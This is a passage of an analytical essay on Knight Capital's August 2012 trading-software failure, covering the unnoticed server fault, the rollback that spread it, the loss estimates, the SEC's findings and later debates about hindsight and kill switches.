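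Knight's order handling system did not notify SMARS that the customers' orders were complete, so neither system looked faulty on its own. A specialist checking the order handling system would have found 212 customer orders, all filled, while one checking SMARS would have found it sending out modest orders and getting them filled, which is normal for a router.

According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the 2005 changes also broke the code that reported Power Peg's trades back to the trading strategies, so the strategies' records of their own positions were wrong. If the reporting had worked, staff could have seen which strategy the positions belonged to and switched it off. No official source confirms this.

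### The wrong suspects

The staff had nothing to lead them to the fault, so they had to guess, and an unconfirmed insider account describes how they did it. Knight called in engineers and quantitative researchers, the people who design trading models. The group first suspected the researchers' work, since researchers were not known for their programming, and shut off the new and experimental trading algorithms. They left the retail program on because its code had already run for three days without errors.

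If this is what happened, it was reasonable, because Knight's recent accidents had come from a trading desk. In October 2011, according to the SEC, one of its market making desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated automatic price quotes from it on Monday morning, losing nearly $7.5 million. The same desk had more erroneous trades in the months before July 2012. People who had lived through those events would naturally check the trading models before the router.

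Traders at other firms, who had less information, also misjudged the fault. The Wall Street Journal's sources, as quoted by KALW, suspected that algorithms had accidentally duplicated trades, rather than that the problem was confined to a single server, "as has happened in the past". They were right about the duplication, but the fault had begun on a single server.

Nanex offered the most elaborate outside explanation. It theorized that Knight had accidentally released a test program, and that staff would have suspected the new market making software first and restarted it, which would also have restarted the test program. The SEC's findings contradict this theory, but Nanex was right that the new software was the obvious thing to suspect and that the actual cause was something nobody knew was running.

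### A fault that appeared on one server in eight

An intermittent error is harder to trace than one that happens every time. Knight's fault was intermittent because seven of the eight servers processed even orders with the retail flag normally.

Suppose a technician had sent test orders with the flag through SMARS to see what happened, and suppose the router spread orders evenly and at random over its servers. The chance that a single order would miss the faulty server is 7/8, or 87.5 percent. For n orders, the chance that all of them miss it is

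(7/8)ⁿ

which is about 51 percent for five orders and 26 percent for ten. A technician who tried five orders, saw five correct results and declared the retail code healthy would have been wrong about half the time. No source states that anyone ran such a test on 1 August, and the SEC did not describe how SMARS shared out its orders.

Checking each server separately was the better approach. While the fault was confined to the eighth server, that machine must have been sending far more child orders than the others, and a count of orders per server would have exposed it. Nobody has disclosed whether Knight's technicians had such a count available.

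Bloomberg News, citing two people briefed on the matter, reported that Knight's staff looked through eight sets of software before they determined what had happened. If these were eight different programs, the search covered much of the trading platform. The phrase may also be a garbled reference to the eight SMARS servers, which would mean that the staff eventually did compare the machines. The SEC did not explain how or when the staff identified the cause.

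### Searching without a plan in a live market

The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff when a significant problem developed. Knight relied primarily on its technology team to find and fix the fault "in a live trading environment" while the system kept sending millions of orders.

The clues to the fault were scattered across Knight, and the firm had given nobody the job of putting them together. Senior staff were watching the positions, traders and supervisors were taking the exchange's calls, and the 97 warning emails sat unused in inboxes. It would have been useful to have a procedure for such incidents, which usually puts one person in charge of gathering what everybody has seen and keeping a list of what they have tried.

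Working on a live system also made it hard to learn from each attempted repair. Prices were moving, partly because of Knight's own trades, and PMON, the screen that showed positions, lagged in heavy trading. A technician who checked it a minute after making a change could have been seeing positions from before the change. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, staff were also rolling back trading algorithms at about the time they changed the router, which would have made it hard to tell which change had which effect.

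### The rollback

The most damaging repair was a rollback, the removal of new software to return to the previous version. According to the SEC, Knight uninstalled the new retail code from the seven servers where it had been working correctly, which caused further customer orders to start Power Peg on those servers, as had already happened on the eighth.

The eighth server had never received the new code, so the rollback left it unchanged and made the seven good servers identical to it. If SMARS spread the flagged orders evenly, one in eight reached bad code before the rollback and all of them did afterwards. If the technicians rolled back the servers one at a time, the share rose by another eighth with each server they finished.

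The rollback's effect on the number of trades is harder to work out. It did not stop the orders already running on the eighth server, and each new order added its own stream of child orders. If the 212 customer orders had been spread evenly across the eight servers, 26 or 27 would have gone to the eighth server at the start, and the other 185 or so could have gone wrong only after the rollback. On that assumption, the rise would have been at most about eightfold. The SEC did not publish how many of the 212 started before the rollback and how many after.

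The SEC's order states that Knight received the 212 orders before the market opened, but also that the rollback caused "additional incoming parent orders" to start Power Peg later in the morning. Perhaps some orders reached Knight early but another of its systems passed them to SMARS only later, or SMARS received them again when the technicians restarted the servers. Either explanation would make the two statements consistent, but both are guesses.

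#### Why it was a sensible guess

Technicians roll software back because it is quick and removes any mistake in the new version without their having to diagnose it. It also usually has a good chance of working. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) attributes roughly 70 percent of outages to changes in a live system. Knight had just changed SMARS, the change was taking full effect that morning, and the trouble started at the opening bell. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues quoted industry experts who said that a launch of new software would normally put programmers on high alert.

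By then the staff may have had good evidence that the fault was in the router, SMARS. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, engineers worked out from the system's logs that orders were leaving the trading servers correctly and that SMARS was filling them many times over. They rolled SMARS back to a version they believed was good, hoping to keep trading. If this account is accurate, they had found the faulty component but were mistaken about which version was at fault.

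A rollback restores the earlier state of affairs only if the old software was sound and receives the same kind of work as before. The previous version of SMARS had run for years without trouble of this kind because no order carried the Power Peg flag. On 1 August customer orders did carry it, and they kept arriving after the technicians returned the router to its July state. A complete rollback would also have had to remove the flag, either by withdrawing Knight from the new program or by switching the flag off in whatever system was setting it. This would have been easy to overlook, because both conditions appeared to be met and only the programmers of the new code had reason to remember that the flag had been reused.

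The rollback also removed the best remaining clue. Until then, seven servers were working correctly and one was not, and comparing them would have led staff to the missing installation. Afterwards, all eight had the same software and could all fail in the same way. The natural conclusion from a failed rollback is that the new code was not at fault. That was correct, but the next step in that reasoning is to look for the fault outside SMARS, when it was inside.

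If the staff had removed the code from one server first and watched that server for a few minutes, they would have limited the damage and might have found the cause. Knight had installed the software in stages and could have removed it the same way. But a few minutes were expensive, and people who believe they have a fix usually don't want to apply it to one server at a time.

In its first public explanation, on 2 August, Knight still said that the problem was related to its installation of trading software, and that it had removed this software from its systems. The botched installation did cause the fault, but a reader would have taken the statement to mean that the new software had placed the orders.

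#### Did the rollback cause the peak at 9:58?

The SEC did not say when the rollback happened. Nanex saw trading drop at 9:48 and 9:52, which might be when technicians restarted the servers, and volume then climbed to its peak at 9:58. The rollback could have caused that late peak, but so could at least two other things.

Trading is heaviest around the opening and then slackens, so a constant amount of extra trading becomes larger relative to normal volume. If Knight added a hypothetical 5 million shares a minute, total volume would be 1.5 times normal in a minute when 10 million shares usually trade, and 3.5 times normal in a minute when 2 million usually trade.

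Other traders also accounted for some of the volume at the 9:58 peak. According to *Too Fast to Fail*, other firms' trading programs soon began buying the stocks that Knight's orders had made cheap and selling the ones they had made expensive, and human traders joined them. The rollback may well have contributed to the peak, since the SEC found it made matters worse, but the public evidence cannot show by how much.

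### Was 45 minutes unusually long?

People in the trading business were surprised that the fault ran for so long. David Lauer, who had traded at a high-speed firm until the year before, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that "even just a minute or two would have been surprising to me". Howard Tai, an analyst of high-speed trading at the consultancy Aite Group, said that all the firms where he had worked built several warning signals into every system and had an automatic kill switch for when those failed. Securities professionals also told Bloomberg News that a firm can typically disable a trading program instantly.

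These comments concern how long a firm should take to stop trading, not how long it takes to find a software fault, which Knight's staff were trying to do for most of the 45 minutes. INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group*, a business school commentary, made the opposite case, that the computers worked so fast that there was little time to stop them. This is unpersuasive because the orders continued for about 40 minutes after the exchange's call.

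Forty-five minutes does not look slow for diagnosis alone when compared with the major outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. According to the account Cloudflare published the same day, a change to a database's access permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that read it, and that software crashed across Cloudflare's network.

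Cloudflare's engineers knew within minutes that something was wrong, but the symptoms led them at first to suspect a very large attack. The system produced a new copy of the file every five minutes, and because the permission change had reached only part of the database, some copies were good and others bad. The network therefore recovered and failed again, which a simple software error does not usually cause. The company's public status page, which ran on other infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. Most traffic was flowing normally about three hours after the first failures.

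At both Knight and Cloudflare, a change had reached only some of the machines, so the fault appeared in some places or at some moments and not in others, and the engineers' first explanation was wrong. Cloudflare's network recovered when the company went back to an earlier version of the file, because that version was sound and the software was reading it under the same conditions as before. But when Knight went back to an earlier version of its router, the fault spread to seven more servers.

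Cloudflare's outage shows that capable people with good tools can need hours to find a cause. One outage cannot establish how long diagnosis normally takes, though, and Cloudflare's engineers were dealing with a far larger network. Knight's staff had to find the fault while the firm remained connected to the market.

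## What would an earlier stop have saved?

Nobody at Knight needed to understand the fault in order to end it. Disconnecting a router from the exchanges stops its orders whatever the cause, and engineers can then look for the cause without the loss growing. The damage depends on how quickly people notice the problem, decide to act and disconnect the system:

loss = loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to disconnect)

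Diagnosis adds to this total only when people insist on understanding the fault before they act, because it then lengthens the time to decide.

Knight noticed the problem within five minutes. The time needed to disconnect is unknown, but a kill switch typically works at once. Knight therefore probably spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do, which in practice meant searching for the fault.

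In other failures, noticing is the slow part. When opening auctions failed at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) in 2023, the exchange did not know the full scope of the problem for nearly 90 minutes, according to RTTNews. A quicker decision would have helped little without that knowledge.

Diagnosing the fault before a stop helps only by making the stop narrower. SMARS, the router at fault, carried roughly a tenth of Knight's trading, and anyone who knew it was the source could have disconnected it alone. At 9:35 the staff knew only that the trouble was somewhere in Knight, so the only stop sure to work was to disconnect the whole firm.

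### How Knight lost the money

Knight Capital Group announced on 2 August that it had traded out of the entire unwanted position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million. In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital Group (2012) raised the cost to $461.1 million, consisting of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. This matches the SEC's figure of more than $460 million. The $764.3 million loss reported in the press was Knight's loss for the whole quarter, and almost half of it was an accounting entry for the low price at which Knight's rescuers got their shares.

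The trading loss came from buying high and selling low on a large scale. Suppose a firm's buying steadily pushes a stock from $20.00 to $20.80, so that it pays $20.40 on average. If the price falls back to $20.00 before the firm can sell, it loses 40 cents on every share. A firm that sells shares it does not own has the reverse problem, because it drives the price down and must then buy the shares back at a higher price.

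*Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) described only Knight's purchases, which left it with overvalued shares to sell back into the market. Nearly half of the gross position was short, so Knight must have lost heavily there too. *Slow-moving capital and execution costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam, 2021) found that stocks in which Knight built large long positions rose by about four percent during the episode, and those in which it built large short positions fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to normal.

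A four percent price move explains only part of the loss. Even if Knight had bought and sold every share at the worst price of the morning, it would have lost only $266 million, or four percent of its $6.65 billion gross position. The actual trading loss was 6.9 percent. Some stocks moved much further than average, and Knight may have held more of those. Rexrode (2012), in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*, reported that Abercrombie & Fitch rose nine percent within minutes and Harley-Davidson fell 12 percent. Knight may also have lost money buying and selling the same stock, which would leave no position behind. The ordinary gap between buying and selling prices probably mattered little, since a cent on each of the 397 million shares comes to about $4 million.

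The rest of the loss may have come from closing the position. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that the investment bank Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount, but not how large the discount was. Knight had little bargaining power. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012) lists about $1.5 billion of equity and $364.8 million of cash on 30 June, so the gross position was more than four times the firm's equity. A buyer that could afford to hold the shares would expect to be paid for the risk.

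Knight could not undo most of the trades either. Rexrode reported that the NYSE cancelled trades in only six smaller stocks with wide price swings, including Wizzard Software, which had gone from $3.50 to more than $14. Knight's trades in the other 148 stocks apparently stood. Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would have spared it from buying back so many of the mistaken trades, but the SEC refused, according to an Associated Press report carried by Lincoln Daily News (2012). Thomas Joyce, the chief executive, said he respected the decision but that "by any definition this was an error". The report dates the request to the weekend after the loss, which is odd because Knight had said on the Thursday that it had exited the whole position. Cancelling the trades would also have shifted part of the loss to the people who had traded with Knight in good faith.

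On 6 August a group of financial firms paid Knight $400 million for shares that they could convert into 73 percent of the company (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

### What each minute cost

Knight's final trading loss of $457.6 million over 45 minutes works out to $10.2 million a minute, or about $170,000 a second. This is consistent with Popper's figure of about $10 million a minute. On average, Knight made roughly 1,500 trades a second, which added about $2.5 million a second to its gross position. Ten seconds of hesitation added about $25 million of unwanted shares.

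The simplest estimate of what an earlier stop would have saved assumes that the loss grew at a constant rate. The rate probably varied, because NYSE trading volume climbed for most of the episode. A second estimate spreads the loss in proportion to the extra volume that Silver-Greenberg and colleagues measured, which was small in the first minute and greatest at 9:58. It interpolates linearly between their figures and assumes that normal volume was the same in every minute.

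| Orders stop after | Loss at a constant rate | Loss weighted by NYSE volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $18 million |
| 28 minutes (the volume peak) | $285 million | $306 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $458 million | $458 million |

On these figures, a stop at five minutes, when the exchange first called, would have saved $407 million to $440 million, while a stop at 28 minutes would have saved only $150 million to $175 million.

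Both columns are only rough guides. Knight realised the loss when it unwound the positions, not as the orders went out, and a smaller position is cheaper to unwind. If the price of each stock moved in proportion to the shares Knight had bought, the loss would have grown with the square of the position. A stop at five minutes, with one ninth of the position, would then have cut the loss to one eighty-first, or less than $6 million. This assumption is probably too simple, but it suggests that an early stop could have saved more than the table shows.

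The volume figures cover everyone's trading on one exchange, so they include trades by other firms reacting to Knight's orders and leave out Knight's trades elsewhere. Volume is also normally higher just after the opening. If normal volume per minute were three times as high in the first five minutes as later, the weighted loss at five minutes would be about $50 million, almost the same as if the loss had grown at a constant rate.

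Knight could have survived any of these five-minute losses. According to Popper, the firm had lost $35.4 million in May 2012 because of Nasdaq's technical problems on Facebook's first day of trading, and it continued operating. A $51 million loss would have been comparable.

### Why stopping is hard

A firm deciding whether to stop trading knows that stopping will hurt its business but can't be sure what loss it will prevent. Once disconnected, it cannot trade, and its customers have to send their orders elsewhere. It also cannot adjust the positions it already holds as prices move.

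Market makers have a further reason to hesitate before they stop trading. Cendrowski (2012), in *Why Knight won't be the only one*, wrote that other high-speed traders can switch off the instant they sense trouble, but that firms like Knight must stay open. He quoted Bernard Donefer, a professor of information systems, who said that "market makers are required to stay in the market". Knight was also a Designated Market Maker, responsible to the NYSE for orderly trading in particular stocks. These duties explain some reluctance to stop, but not a 45-minute delay, because Cendrowski made an exception for a major error.

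Knight's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a stop would have cost. Market making revenue was $204.9 million in the third quarter of 2011, or about $3.2 million per trading day, and revenue for the whole firm was about $6.2 million per day. At the average rate of loss, the fault cost as much as a day of market making revenue every 19 seconds.

The revenue Knight would have lost by closing for a morning doesn't include later losses from customers who might not have come back. E-Trade and Vanguard stopped sending orders to Knight after the loss, Rexrode reported, and TD Ameritrade ran tests before it resumed. By October, however, Knight reported that its market making clients had been among the first to return and that its share of trading had largely recovered. Since customers came back after Knight nearly collapsed, they would probably also have come back if it had only closed for a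 morning.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and concluded that the technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, an earlier stop would have required someone to decide on the spot, with incomplete information, to shut down one of the largest traders of shares in the country.

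### When is a stop worth its cost?

A simple rule can turn this decision into a comparison that a firm makes in advance. Let p be the probability that there is a serious fault, r the loss per minute if there is one, t the number of minutes people would otherwise wait, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is the better choice when

p × r × t > C

Suppose the fault costs $10 million a minute, the staff want five more minutes to investigate, and a stop costs $1 million. Waiting puts $50 million at risk, and a stop is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds 1/50, or 2 percent. (Strictly, people who wait and then find a fault must pay for the stop as well, which makes the threshold 1/51. The difference is too small to matter.)

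The threshold stays low under assumptions less favourable to stopping. If a stop cost a whole day of the firm's revenue, $6.2 million, the threshold would be about 12 percent. If waiting five minutes put only $18 million at risk, the volume-weighted estimate for the first five minutes, it would be about 34 percent. By 9:35 Knight's staff knew that something was badly wrong, so p was close to 1, and waiting would have made sense only if stopping cost about as much as the loss it prevented.

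The weakness of this argument is that nobody at Knight knew r at 9:35. The $10 million a minute comes from the final loss, and PMON, the screen that showed Knight's positions, was running late. Staff could still have made a crude estimate from the size of the positions. If the positions had grown at a constant rate, the gross position would have reached about $740 million after five minutes, and an average move of one percent against the firm would have cost more than $7 million. Few people do this sum well in an emergency, which is a good reason to choose the threshold beforehand.

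The rule also changes how much false alarms matter. In the earlier example with invented figures, only about 9 percent of alarms were real. With $50 million at risk and a stopping cost of $1 million, stopping for every alarm would still pay, because eleven stops, ten of them needless, would cost $11 million and prevent a loss of $50 million. The calculation assumes that real faults are as expensive as Knight's, and most software faults cost far less. Staff may also hesitate to shut the firm down after ten false alarms.

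### The exchange that halted itself

On 8 July 2015 the NYSE faced a similar decision and chose to stop trading. According to *NYSE explains why it went down Wednesday* (Lorenzetti, 2015), the exchange had installed new software on one trading unit ahead of an industry test. As customers connected that morning, the unit had trouble communicating with the gateways, the machines that connect customers to the exchange, because the gateways lacked the matching configuration. The exchange updated the gateways and opened as usual at 9:30, but the update spread the problem. At 11:09 it announced that it was investigating a technical issue, and at 11:32 it suspended all trading. It reopened at 3:10 p.m., after restarting the whole system.

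The NYSE's failure closely resembled Knight's up to the last step. In both cases a staged installation left machines with mismatched software, and an attempted repair made things worse. But the NYSE stopped before it had found the cause. Its statement, quoted by The Next Web (2015), described a decision to suspend trading "as we worked to identify the cause and resolve it". In a television interview that Bloomberg published under the mistaken title *NYSE Shut Down Likely Due to Power Outage* (2015), Tom Farley, the exchange's president, said he lacked "the level of trust in our systems that is required". Unlike Knight, the NYSE had a crisis playbook that included deciding whether to suspend trading, and Farley told CNBC that the exchange had followed it, as Markets Media reported.

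The NYSE was not especially quick to stop, taking two hours from the opening and 23 minutes from its own public notice. It was also under less pressure than Knight, because its fault interfered with customers' orders but did not pile up positions at $10 million a minute. Stopping also did less harm to the market, because other exchanges went on trading the same stocks. *NYSE Outage Aftermath Barely Registers* (Flanagan, 2015) quotes a report by the brokerage ITG that called the market's reaction "muted at best".

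The Christian Science Monitor's *NYSE says bad software upgrade caused Wednesday outage* called the shutdown a black eye for the New York Stock Exchange, even though it had little effect on the day's trading. John Allspaw, the engineer who had criticised the SEC's account of Knight, and three colleagues submitted an opinion piece to the New York Times praising the halt as a success that everyone should celebrate. Allspaw (2019) recounts that the newspaper rejected it and ran one titled "The Bumbling and Irrelevant New York Stock Exchange", which treated the halt as an overreaction to an ordinary glitch.

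Allspaw uses the term "sacrifice decision" for a choice like the NYSE's, in which people accept a definite loss of profit or reputation to avoid a worse one. He objected that critics had blamed Knight for failing to halt and then blamed the NYSE for halting, and that both judgments were easy for people who knew the outcome. He is right that such criticism discourages stopping. A successful stop prevents the larger loss that would have shown it was needed, so the person who orders one may have to defend the smaller loss without that evidence.

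Regulators penalized the NYSE at least partly for what happened before it halted trading. In 2018, the NYSE and two affiliated exchanges agreed to pay $14 million to settle five investigations, the SEC announced. One violation was that they had negligently presented their prices as "automated", meaning available for immediate electronic trading, despite extensive system problems before the shutdown. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, connection problems had escalated until customers could not get quotations for most of the stocks traded there.

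## Did the staff fail, or had the firm given them too little to work with?

In October 2013 Knight's brokerage subsidiary also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which it adopted in 2010 to make brokers control the risks of sending orders to the markets. It charged the firm and blamed no individual employee. According to the SEC, Knight's controls and procedures had been inadequate since at least July 2011, more than a year before the staff had to deal with the fault.

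### The controls Knight lacked

The market access rule required brokers to have pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market. These had to stop orders that would take the firm past a preset capital threshold, as well as erroneous orders, including apparent duplicates. A broker also had to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive had to certify them.

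The SEC found that one trading group at Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that passed their profit-and-loss limits. Knight evidently knew how to build an automatic stop, and had not built one for its order router, SMARS. SMARS had a cap that kept an order's price within 9.5 percent of the best quote, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as all 212 were.

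The SEC traced the gap to the way Knight reviewed its controls. When the rule took effect in 2011, compliance staff worked with the business and technology units to list the firm's existing controls and confirm that each one worked. This process could not reveal missing controls, and nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In later reviews, employees disagreed about whether the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012 after receiving a report with statements from eight senior employees, all of whom believed that Knight complied.

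An earlier accident had given Knight a reason to look further. In October 2011, a test-data error cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, about as much as the August 2012 fault cost every 44 seconds. In response, Knight limited the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after receiving an execution, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist.

The SEC criticized these changes because they prevented only a repeat of the same error. Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The second change came close to what SMARS needed, because it made a system halt in response to its own trades. Judging from the SEC's description of the fault, a similar rule that halted SMARS once it had traded more shares than the customer ordered would have stopped Power Peg.

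If the SEC is right, the staff monitoring trading on 1 August were the only safeguard left after the router, and they had no automated alerts or instructions on when to disconnect. The 45 minutes they took would then be poor evidence of how quickly a prepared team could act. The lack of alerts and instructions is a good explanation for the slow search for the cause but a weaker one for the failure to stop trading, because the staff knew by 9:35 that the problem was serious and came from inside Knight.

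The answer depends largely on whether Knight had a kill switch. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that it did, but this is unconfirmed. If it did, someone could have used it 40 minutes earlier, and the decision to wait matters more. If it did not, the firm had left its staff without the one tool that could have stopped the trading before they found the fault. The SEC found only that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS, which is consistent with both possibilities.

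### What the SEC's order leaves out

John Allspaw, an engineer who annotated the SEC's order paragraph by paragraph, argues that it cannot serve as an explanation of the failure. In his Kitchen Soap commentary, he accepts that the SEC did its job properly by comparing Knight's conduct with the rules, but he objects to readers treating the order as a postmortem. Engineers in his field, web operations, write postmortems after failures. They first establish how the people closest to the work understood what was happening, and then recommend changes.

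He objects above all to counterfactuals, statements about what people could or should have done. Nobody checked the eighth server, but that does not explain what the technician did instead. An explanation has to show why the technician's actions made sense at the time, given their goals and information. Safety researchers call the assumption that people do what makes sense to them the local rationality principle.

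Allspaw also warns of outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. He asks whether readers would think Knight's precautions equally poor if the same mistakes had cost $1,000. He thinks the rule's wording encourages this habit, because firms learn whether their controls were "appropriate" or "reasonably designed" only after an accident.

The SEC published no account from anyone who worked on the fault. Allspaw listed questions that he would have put to them, among them:

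- What made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code?
- Was there any sign that the eighth server was different?
- What was the team paying attention to during the installation?
- Did the symptoms on 1 August look like something the team had seen before?
- Which signals suggested that a rollback might help?
- What measurements guided the responders, and did they have to improvise tools?
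- How did they communicate, and did they discuss what to do or act individually?
- Did people outside the technical teams direct the response?

*The Knight Capital Disaster* answers two of these, but its account of a script that wrongly reported success and logs that pointed engineers to SMARS is unconfirmed. Without reliable answers, nobody can fairly judge the responders. The SEC's order would read the same whether a team chose the rollback after ruling out several alternatives or a single technician acted on a hunch.

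Allspaw underrates what the SEC's order reveals about the firm, though. He wrote that its section on capital thresholds had little explanatory value, but that section describes PMON and the 33 Account, and is the best available evidence of what senior staff could see. He also asked where Knight got its confidence in its systems, but skipped most of the passage on compliance reviews, which answers part of that question. Knight's managers had a list of controls that worked, and colleagues who believed the list was enough had signed off.

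The order was never tested in court, and it has other limits as evidence. The SEC wrote it to establish violations and had little reason to include unrelated facts. Its findings that Knight lacked particular controls are probably reliable, because investigators could check them against the firm's systems and documents. Its statements that a procedure "could have" prevented the loss are judgments. It includes almost nothing about what employees thought, except that the chief executive and his colleagues believed Knight complied. The finding that Knight "willfully" broke the rule meant only that the firm knew what it was doing, not necessarily that it knew it was breaking a rule.

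### Hindsight and a rule from 2010

In a comment below Allspaw's post, Richard Cook, a researcher on accidents in complex systems, argued that no postmortem could escape hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is known. He wrote that people in laboratory experiments show the bias even after being warned about it. Investigators therefore choose among many possible causes based on their own understanding of accidents, and they usually choose causes that somebody could change. Cook remarked that reports on air crashes never list gravity as a cause. A regulator will look for broken regulations, and by the same reasoning an engineer like Allspaw will look for poor tools and confusing signals.

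Another commenter, signing as "JC", replied that hindsight was irrelevant. The SEC had called for pre-trade controls at the gateway to the market in 2010, and Knight's router still lacked them two years later. Allspaw answered that the rule was far from exact, and that ten trading firms would give ten different definitions of an "appropriate" threshold.

JC's argument about the capital threshold is more convincing. The choice of number matters only if the threshold is connected to the orders, and Knight had not connected one. Even a recklessly high threshold, equal to the firm's entire equity of about $1.5 billion, would have blocked further orders after about ten minutes if the positions grew at a constant rate.

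Other criticisms in the order rely on hindsight. The SEC faulted Knight for not having a second technician check the installation, not monitoring the error emails and not retesting Power Peg in 2005. It based these criticisms on the rule's general duty to manage risk, and it already knew which omissions had mattered. By the standards of July 2012, it is fair to blame the firm for the missing threshold, but the case against the technician or the people who received the emails is much weaker.

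### How "if only" steers the remedy

After an accident, people easily imagine someone acting differently, such as the technician copying the code to the eighth server. *Choosing remedies after accidents* (Morris, Moore and Sim, 1999) tested whether such thoughts affect the remedies people choose. Participants read about a factory that had started making a new lawn mower on an old assembly line. The mowers arrived at uneven intervals, so workers had begun reaching up the line for the next one. One of them, Paul, lost his balance and knocked a mower onto delicate instruments, stopping production for more than three hours.

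In a pilot study, 54 students rated two remedies, changing the workers and changing their environment, and only 13 percent rated changing the workers as better. In the later experiments, participants first completed or chose a sentence beginning "if only" about either Paul or the assembly line, then considered remedies. The table shows the share of each group that favoured changing the workers.

| Participants | No "if only" | "If only" about the worker | "If only" about the assembly line |
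|---|---|---|---|
| 54 students (pilot) | 13% | – | – |
| 58 management students | – | 56% | 13% |
| 93 museum visitors | – | 49% | 21% |
| 62 students, assigned at random | 12% | 24% | 9% |

The management students and museum visitors picked their own "if only", so their answers may reflect opinions they already held. The last experiment avoided this problem by assigning people at random, but the effect was smaller. Each group had only about 20 people, so the gap between 24 and 12 percent amounts to two or three people. The reliable difference was between the two groups who had written an "if only" sentence. When Morris and colleagues reversed the order with another 73 students, thinking about a remedy first did not change the "if only" thoughts people endorsed.

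The researchers deliberately chose a fictional accident for which retraining workers was a poor remedy, and most participants still preferred to redesign the line. The results therefore suggest only that thinking first about a person's mistake makes some people more likely to try to correct the person.

At Knight, wishing that the technician had copied the code suggests having a second technician check the work. That would have worked this time, but it would have left the router without a limit when the next fault came. The SEC went further, requiring a consultant to review how Knight installed software, its order routers, its incident response plans and the automatic link between capital thresholds and orders. The experiments are therefore a better warning to people who retell the story than to the SEC. A reteller will see a test of the responders' judgment when starting from the rollback,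 but a machine that should have stopped without the responders when starting from the missing limit.

### Accidents in tightly linked systems

Another explanation focuses on how the parts of a system affect each other rather than on individual mistakes. Its best-known advocate in this debate is Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On 2 October 2012, two months after Knight's loss, she spoke on the first panel of an SEC public discussion of market technology. She said that in many accidents each component had worked as expected, but the components had interacted in unexpected ways. Wladawsky-Berger (2012) quotes her more general claim that safety and reliability are "different properties", so a system of reliable parts can still be unsafe.

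Much of Knight's system fits this description, since the seven updated servers, the order handling system and the 33 Account each did their job. But the lost share counter and the missed server were ordinary defects that a test or a check could have found. Leveson's view better explains why nobody could see the whole fault from one place than how it got there.

Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, ask whether good organisation can prevent such accidents. They start from two older theories. One is from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some technologies will have accidents whatever their operators do, because their parts interact in ways that operators cannot immediately understand and affect each other so directly that people have little time to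 intervene. He added that safety measures can increase the danger by making a system more complicated or its operators overconfident. Knight's rollback was at least an example of a safety measure backfiring, since this standard precaution spread the fault.

The rival theory comes from studies of organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for long periods with few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this record to habits such as reporting small failures, distrusting simple explanations and letting the people with the most expertise lead when something goes wrong.

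With colleagues, Min and Borch conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They also studied Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with about 50 employees, through 23 interviews, three visits and 324 pages of internal documents. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables that Tyler used to monitor its trading in the United States. Its trading system, housed in the exchange's data centre in Illinois, kept working normally. An automated alert reached the staff, and the head of trading took charge under a written procedure. He tried a slower monitoring tool supplied by the exchange, judged it inadequate and activated the kill switch, although the firm was not facing excessive losses.

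Tyler had most of what Knight's staff lacked, and the process still took almost 30 minutes. Min and Borch think that a critical failure would probably have brought a faster response, but they conclude that firms may also need comprehensive automated protection. One incident is weak evidence, but it suggests that preparation can make people willing to stop early without making them fast. Min and Borch acknowledge that Tyler went further than most firms and had an interest in looking reliable.

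They combine the two theories, concluding that careful habits can contain many failures inside a firm, but that automated markets remain prone to accidents and one firm's sensible precaution can harm everyone else. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, many firms' systems paused trading because their data looked unreliable, which made the fall worse.

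Perrow's theory implies that even excellent staff would sometimes fail in a situation like Knight's, while his critics would attribute the outcome mainly to how the firm had prepared them. The Knight case cannot show which theory is right, because under both, a firm without basic precautions is likely to have an accident.

### The deadline and the regulator

Organisations also choose how much time their staff get. The retail programme had been public since November 2011, but in February 2012 the SEC began proceedings to decide whether to reject it. Until the SEC approved it on 3 July, firms could not be sure that it would start, which may have discouraged them from finishing their preparations early. The exchange launched it 29 days later, although the proposal allowed up to 90 days, according to the SEC's February notice (SEC, 2012), so the launch could have waited until 1 October. The programme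 was voluntary, so Knight could also have joined late, at the risk of losing customers to faster competitors. No public record describes how Knight's managers weighed that risk against the risk of a mistake.

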